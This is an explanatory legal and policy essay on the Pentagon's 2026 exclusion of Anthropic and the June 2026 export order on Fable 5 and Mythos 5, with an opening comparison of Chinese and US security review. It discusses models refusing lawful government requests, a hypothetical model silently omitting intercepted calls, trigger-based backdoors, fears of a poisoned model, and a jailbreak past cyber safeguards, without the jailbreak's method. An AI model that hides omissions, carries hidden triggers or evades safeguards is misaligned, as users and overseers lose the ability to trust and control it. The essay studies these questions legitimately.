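The danger is that officials will judge investors' trustworthiness by how much those investors promise to spend. In March 2025 the Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Even if the money had no effect, investors from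 other countries might reasonably wonder whether spending would help them become "known".

### What each government can keep secret

ICAS's *Reform and Opening Up Reloaded* (2019) compares the finality of China's security decisions to that of an American president's decisions. The comparison is fair for the judgement itself, since no court in either country can overturn it by ruling that a purchase was safe. But the procedures differ. An American court can make officials show the company their unclassified evidence, while Meta had no right to see such evidence in China.

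Both governments have good reasons for some secrecy. If an informant has told American officials about an investor's meetings with Chinese intelligence, publishing that evidence could expose the informant. Companies also reveal their technology and business plans when they file with the committee, and they would disclose less if competitors could read the filings. China could argue that by explaining a ban in detail, it would reveal to the United States which technologies it considers most valuable and show other founders how to arrange their companies to avoid a ban.

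These are better reasons for withholding particular facts than for withholding everything. When the committee objected to Broadcom's bid, a Treasury official wrote to the companies' lawyers that Broadcom might cut Qualcomm's research spending and so help Huawei lead in 5G networks. The letter became public, so anyone could judge the argument. China also disclosed more in the general rules it issued after the Manus ban than in the ban itself.

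China also keeps more of its review system secret than the United States does. The American committee reports every year on how many cases it handles and how they end, so lawyers can estimate a client's chances. China has no duty to publish such reports, according to a guide on Mondaq that describes an earlier version of its system. Investors in China have to infer the policy from the few cases that become public. Kenneth Zhou believes the Manus ban was probably the first of its kind in AI to be publicly reported.

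China could give companies a right like the one in *Ralls* without publishing anything. Its officials could have told Meta privately which technology they believed had left China without a licence, and asked for a response before ordering the company to sell. Meta might then have proposed to leave that technology in China, or shown that Manus had developed it in Singapore.

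## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government can also treat a domestic company as a security threat. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Defense Department, formally determined that using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk. This designation lets officials keep a supplier out of government systems. Anthropic, which had worked for American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, had refused to remove two clauses from its terms.

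### Two clauses and a deadline

Most of this account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The Pentagon had been a satisfied customer. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

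Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and strike a target without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protected Americans less than it seemed to. He repeatedly offered to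 help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. The quarrel then became public. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. He said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

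Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Some agencies, including the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal". He directed his department to designate the company, and announced that nobody who did business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

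The Pentagon prepared the paperwork after the posts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on the morning of 4 March, and that same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

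### Refusing to buy, excluding and punishing

People who argue about this dispute often confuse three actions the Pentagon can take. It can stop buying Claude, exclude Claude from its systems even when another contractor supplies it, or try to drive away Anthropic's other customers.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers, and Judge Lin's orders leave it free to stop using Claude. Anthropic would have had a much weaker case if Hegseth had quietly ended the contract.

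The exclusion extends beyond the Pentagon's own use of Claude because the Pentagon gets much of its software through contractors, who may build Claude into their products. But Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin that contractors could still use Claude for civilian customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. As Judge Lin described it, the designation would not even have stopped a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write code for a military system.

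Hegseth's post went far beyond that. Read literally, it barred a company that sold boots to the army from buying Claude for its marketing department. Judge Lin called this a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the target. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it, and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he lacked the authority. But he never withdrew the post, and a contractor might well obey an unlawful order from its largest customer, which can punish disobedience by giving the next contract to another company.

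More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with weapons.

Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times that. Anthropic had an interest in a high figure, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. The government did point out that the company's revenue grew in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures by then.

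### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code goes back to 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry exposed military systems to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and other agencies can use it too. Under both, the official must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways:

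| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Procedure | Consult officials and explain to Congress why milder measures would not work | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
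| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She found nothing in the statute to support the "Orwellian notion" that officials could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026).

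On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it heard the case. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they saw this as a fairly contained financial loss to one company, and weighed it against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, a phrase quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk. One of the judges on that panel, Karen LeCraft Henderson, later concluded that the exclusion was unlawful.

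### Judge Lin on the evidence

In his risk assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this. After it delivers a model for use on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself either. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone can use it in operations.

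The government did not dispute this, and its explanation changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updated models. By the summer the government's lawyers told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would "poison" a future version.

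Other AI suppliers could do that too, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Judge Lin found little in the record to justify this distrust.

Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. He later explained that he was referring to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. This arrangement applied only to the two banned uses, though a general who needed an exception urgently might reasonably dislike it.

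He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when speaking to a software vendor. The record does not show what the concern was or that anyone tried to stop the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The government's last example was a set of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Claude had refused in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

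The government's conduct also weakened its case. Besides Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude and Michael's hopeful email, Judge Lin cited the government's interest in Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic announced in April. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. The government could have argued that a model that looks for flaws in software is less dangerous than one that helps to direct a strike, but it submitted no evidence to explain the difference.

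Officials had also skipped required steps. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was assessing the company while negotiating with it, was the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record shows that anyone had considered one. The obvious option was for Anthropic to help replace Claude. Hegseth's letters to Congress also lacked the discussion that the statute requires.

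Judge Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Openly insisting on a contract term does not make a supplier a potential saboteur, even if the insistence is annoying.

### Judge Lin on speech

The First Amendment can protect a government contractor from punishment for its opinions even if it has no right to a contract. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for them. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

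The government's lawyers argued that the real reason for the exclusion was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused in private. The timing gives this argument some support. Hegseth set his deadline two days before Amodei's public refusal, and his demand concerned the contract. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it.

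But Michael himself had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and no mention of a supply-chain risk appears in the record until newspapers reported the dispute.

Judge Lin also used the poisoning theory against the government. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a model whatever the contract said, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign could not explain the designation. If the Pentagon replied that the refusal had revealed something about Anthropic's intentions, it would have to explain why a company planning secret sabotage would first start a public argument about what it was unwilling to do.

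The breadth of the measures made the security explanation harder to believe. Removing Claude from a housing agency does not protect a weapon, and neither does stopping a military contractor from using it for unrelated civilian work. Judge Lin asked at the hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

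On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company and had denied it fair procedure by acting without giving it a chance to respond. She rejected its argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional authority, and she did not order the Pentagon to use Claude.

On procedure, Judge Lin could draw on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court had given Hesai a right much like the one in *Ralls*. Officials must respect that right before they label a company, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Judge Lin saw no reason to give Anthropic less protection than Hesai.

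### The appeals court's dictionary

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk.

He focused on what Anthropic builds into its models. The company admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation then under way abroad. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

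The two courts considered partly different questions. Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, while Judge Katsas asked what Anthropic had put into it before delivery. Both can be right about the technology, because a model can refuse an order on a battlefield even if nobody at Anthropic knows about the order or could change the model's response.

Section 4713 covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its use, among other things. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes how the majority relied on the words' ordinary meanings. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so on this reading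 Anthropic's reasons for its actions do not matter.

Judge Henderson dissented on this point. She read the same list of verbs, together with the law's history, as describing "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" a product.

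The majority's reading has some support in the text, because the 2018 law refers to "any person" where the older one refers to "an adversary", and it applies "maliciously" to only one of the acts it lists. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general final item in light of the earlier ones. Every software company skilfully arranges and controls its product, and most forbid some uses of it. A definition of risk that covers nearly all suppliers does little to identify the dangerous ones, so Judge Henderson seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

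In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. Legislative history may not settle the question, though, because many judges give it little weight when they think the text is clear.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found the procedure fair, because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. The statute allows officials to act first if the need is urgent. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received the determination itself only on 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it.

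According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic also saw a contradiction in the Pentagon's decision to make it keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. The Pentagon can partly answer this, since replacing software that people rely on takes time, and officials may want to stop new uses at once. But such a long phase-out makes it harder to see why officials could not first have given the company a few days to answer a four-page memorandum.

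The two courts disagree on the First Amendment issue of why the same officials acted as they did that week. But Judge Lin reviewed the social media orders as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not support Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

### An openly agreed limit

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon an AI model that plans routes for drones, under a contract that forbids using it to fire weapons without human approval. Two years later a new defence secretary wants to remove the limit, and the company refuses.

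Under Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, the limit is not a supply-chain risk because the company is not an adversary and has not subverted anything by keeping to terms it stated openly.

The D.C. Circuit majority would apply section 4713 differently. The company counts as "any person". If it has trained the model not to fire without approval, it has controlled the product's design, which is enough for "manipulate". The model then blocks a use that the Pentagon wants, which is enough for "deny". The company's aim of preventing accidents makes no difference, and the Pentagon's earlier signature does not seem to help the company either.

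Judge Henderson would stop at "manipulate", because the company has deceived nobody. The answers change if the limit works in another way:

| How the limit works | Section 3252, Judge Lin | Section 4713, majority | Section 4713, Judge Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the contract | Not a risk | A risk if the company could enforce it | Not a risk |
| In the contract and openly trained into the model | Not a risk | A risk | Not a risk |
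| Secretly trained into the model to frustrate the military | Probably a risk | A risk | A risk |

Under all three readings, the Pentagon may act against secret sabotage. They differ on whether it may also act against limits that it knows about and once accepted. Its ordinary remedy for such limits is to buy from another company.

Even when the majority's definition is met, the defence secretary must find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But courts usually defer to such judgements about security, and the majority said that it owed the Pentagon more deference on them. The drone company's protection would therefore depend mostly on the restraint of the official it had just refused. A supplier that negotiates a limit today cannot be sure that the next secretary will not call it a threat.

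### The Pentagon's best case

The Pentagon can make its case without proving that Anthropic is a saboteur. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and that judges should review security decisions.

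Commanders have to know what their tools will do. An intelligence officer might ask a model to search intercepted calls for signs of an attack when some of the callers are Americans. A model trained to avoid surveillance of Americans might refuse, or it might leave out some of the calls without saying so. The omission would be worse because the officer would not know to look elsewhere. People could die as a result, even if nobody at the company had bad intentions.

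Testing reduces this danger but may not remove it. At the oral argument in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to behave well until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may fail to remove the hidden behaviour.

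There is also the democratic argument that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the chief executive of a software company. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A supplier with a popular model could gain considerable influence over military policy by choosing which uses to permit, much as Musk did with Starlink.

The Pentagon can also argue that ending its own contract would have left Claude inside other contractors' products. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not given this reason and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. She cited a rule against subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has barred. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and some uses of Claude may qualify, so she may have underestimated the gap in the ordinary rules.

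These arguments justify caution about relying on any AI model in combat, and they give the Pentagon good reasons to choose a supplier that accepts its terms. They are much weaker grounds for singling out Anthropic as a security risk, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests and none can fully explain how its models work. A rule requiring tests of every developer's models and a list of each model's built-in refusals would address the uncertainty more directly.

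### The industry's reply and the label's present effect

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argues that the D.C. Circuit has turned a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing American suppliers. Its objection is predictable, since its members sell technology to the government and want to keep control of their terms, but the ruling does threaten their bargaining power. A company that refused a Pentagon demand could already lose a contract, and now it could also lose its place in other contractors' products.

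The Pentagon may come to regret excluding Anthropic. Commercial technology companies can earn money elsewhere, and some may decide that a modest defence contract is not worth the risk. The Pentagon would then have fewer suppliers to choose from, which is the kind of dependence it says it fears. Other companies will accept its terms. Several large developers could probably afford either to turn down the contracts or to accept the terms.

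Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did retired military officers and 149 former judges. The number of briefs has no legal weight, but the employees' support is unusual because Anthropic's exclusion might benefit their employers.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had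 favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, but the split with Judge Lin and the importance of the statute also make a rehearing more likely.

The government had already appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit, so the two courts could disagree about whether the Pentagon retaliated, and the Supreme Court might have to settle it.

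For now, the exclusion under section 4713 still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, including products its contractors provide to it. Judge Lin's ruling removed the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and it stops most federal agencies from carrying out the President's order. Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude, and military contractors may use it in their other work. The Commerce Department's separate export order in June added to Anthropic's difficulties.

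Contractors may still decide that it is safer to avoid Anthropic altogether. Since the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome have advised them to consider whether to stop using its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That is sensible advice for a company that does not want to maintain separate software for the Pentagon and its other customers. A lawful exclusion from defence work can therefore produce some of the wider boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

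## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded that evening by switching both off for all its customers. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June.

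Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters meant to block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's best hacking models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

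### From the first call to the withdrawal

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

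The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

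Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic then needed permission to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

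The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a French student in Boston as well as a bank in Paris. Blocking foreign internet addresses might have excluded the bank but not the student. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it risked locking out some of the researchers who could repair the flaw, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

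Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He listed these "trusted partners" in an annex to a second letter, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic now had to check only whether an organisation was on the list, not the nationalities of its staff.

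The second letter left Fable under the order, so it did not help the general public, and Glasswing's foreign partners still had to wait. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Officials trusted the organisations on the list, so they did not have to rely on the safeguards. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so an organisation could lose its access without having done anything wrong.

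Before Lutnick lifted the rest of the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic, in more than 99 per cent of cases it stops the technique that Amazon found. It also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and these go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak would score higher if it added more to what attackers could already do with existing tools, helped with more kinds of attack, needed less skill to use, or was easier to find.

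On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable returned the next day. The word "now" implies something had changed, and the new classifier is the only technical change Anthropic has described.

### A cyber weapon or a minor flaw

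David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government showed how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government used export law as a last resort. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had taken the warning seriously.

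In his letter, Lutnick also expressed a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026, a Reuters report). He did not give the facts behind this fear.

Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that result is right, no American export order could have kept this ability from China.

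Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but people outside the company also took its side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

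Both sides may be right about the facts they describe. Amazon's report recorded what its researchers had obtained in a couple of days, and someone with more time might have obtained more. Because the safeguards restricted one of the world's best hacking models, an official could reasonably worry more about how quickly somebody had got past them than about a few minor vulnerabilities. But Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The company suspects that no developer can yet prevent narrow jailbreaks.

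The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. It bypassed extra safeguards that Fable 5 had and Mythos 5 did not, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. A dispute over those partners is a better explanation for this part of the order. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the Glasswing list after officials approved an earlier version. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. The company that the press named denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

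If so, the order was less hasty than it looked. But officials would also have had weeks to write an explanation, which weakens the excuse for sending the order without one.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he described this kind of assessment as the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought the old ones strong but not strong enough for so capable a model, or may have tested them only after the order, but the public record doesn't settle the question.

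Some people suspected that the order was revenge. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) noted that nobody had explained why the government acted against this company alone. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, which gives the official's explanation some support. A capability threshold is a fair basis for a rule, but the government had not published this one before Anthropic released Fable.

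### Is a reply to a prompt an export?

Export law covers "technology" as well as goods and software. The regulations define technology, roughly, as information required to develop, produce or use another item that the law controls. A model's weights fit this definition fairly well, and Rozenshtein considers them the government's clearest case. But Fable's weights stay on servers, where its users cannot access them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter named the models but not their weights, and did not identify any controlled item that they help to make or use.

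Inside the United States, a deemed export also requires a "release" of the technology to a foreign national. In 2016 the export bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this reasoning to Anthropic's models, whose users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights, design or source code.

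The government's best reply is the risk of distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities, so its owner gets something valuable without copying the first model's weights. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs do this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the danger in court.

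The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing access to a model with the older problem of object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly cannot read. With a lot of work, an engineer can reconstruct from it the readable source code that programmers write, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release either.

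The comparison is good, though a court would want to know how much each method recovers and how often people use it. The bigger problem with the distillation argument is that it applies to every model that answers questions, including all those the government left alone. Distillation also takes a huge number of prompts, and a company can limit or ban customers who send that many without cutting off someone who sends ten.

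Rozenshtein raises a narrower theory. The regulations control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer containing information needed to build or use them might itself count as technology. The model would clearly have released that answer to the user. Take a French engineer who lives in Boston on a work visa. Lutnick's order required a licence in all three of these cases:

| What the engineer receives | Is it a release of controlled technology? |
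|---|---|
| A copy of Fable's weights | Probably |
| Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool | Arguably |
| A recipe for onion soup | Only if any access to the model counts |

The government could defend applying the order to harmless answers, such as one about soup, as a precaution, since nobody can know in advance which answers will be dangerous if the safeguards fail. On Rozenshtein's analysis, that defence depends on whether Anthropic's filters work, which is the fact in dispute. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers the model has not yet given are at most potential access.

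For users abroad, the question is whether letting them use a program on an American server counts as exporting it. In opinions going back to 2009, the bureau said that it does not, as long as they cannot download the program and receive no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies had based their compliance on this view for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), and three of the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency may change its position, but it would normally tell the people who relied on the old one.

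Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The government has a decent argument for applying it widely, because if Anthropic cannot tell who its users are, a ban limited to China might not stop an intelligence officer in Beijing from posing as a student in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government's argument is weakest for Anthropic's own staff, because the company knew who they were.

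The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. Members of Congress asked whether officials had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets for such controls. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one, which is a stronger answer under the first provision than under the second.

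Anthropic's possible defences have weaknesses too. The regulations exempt software that is widely available to the public, which might cover Fable, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But to use this exemption, Anthropic would have to argue that it had distributed Fable to the public, after arguing that its users never receive it.

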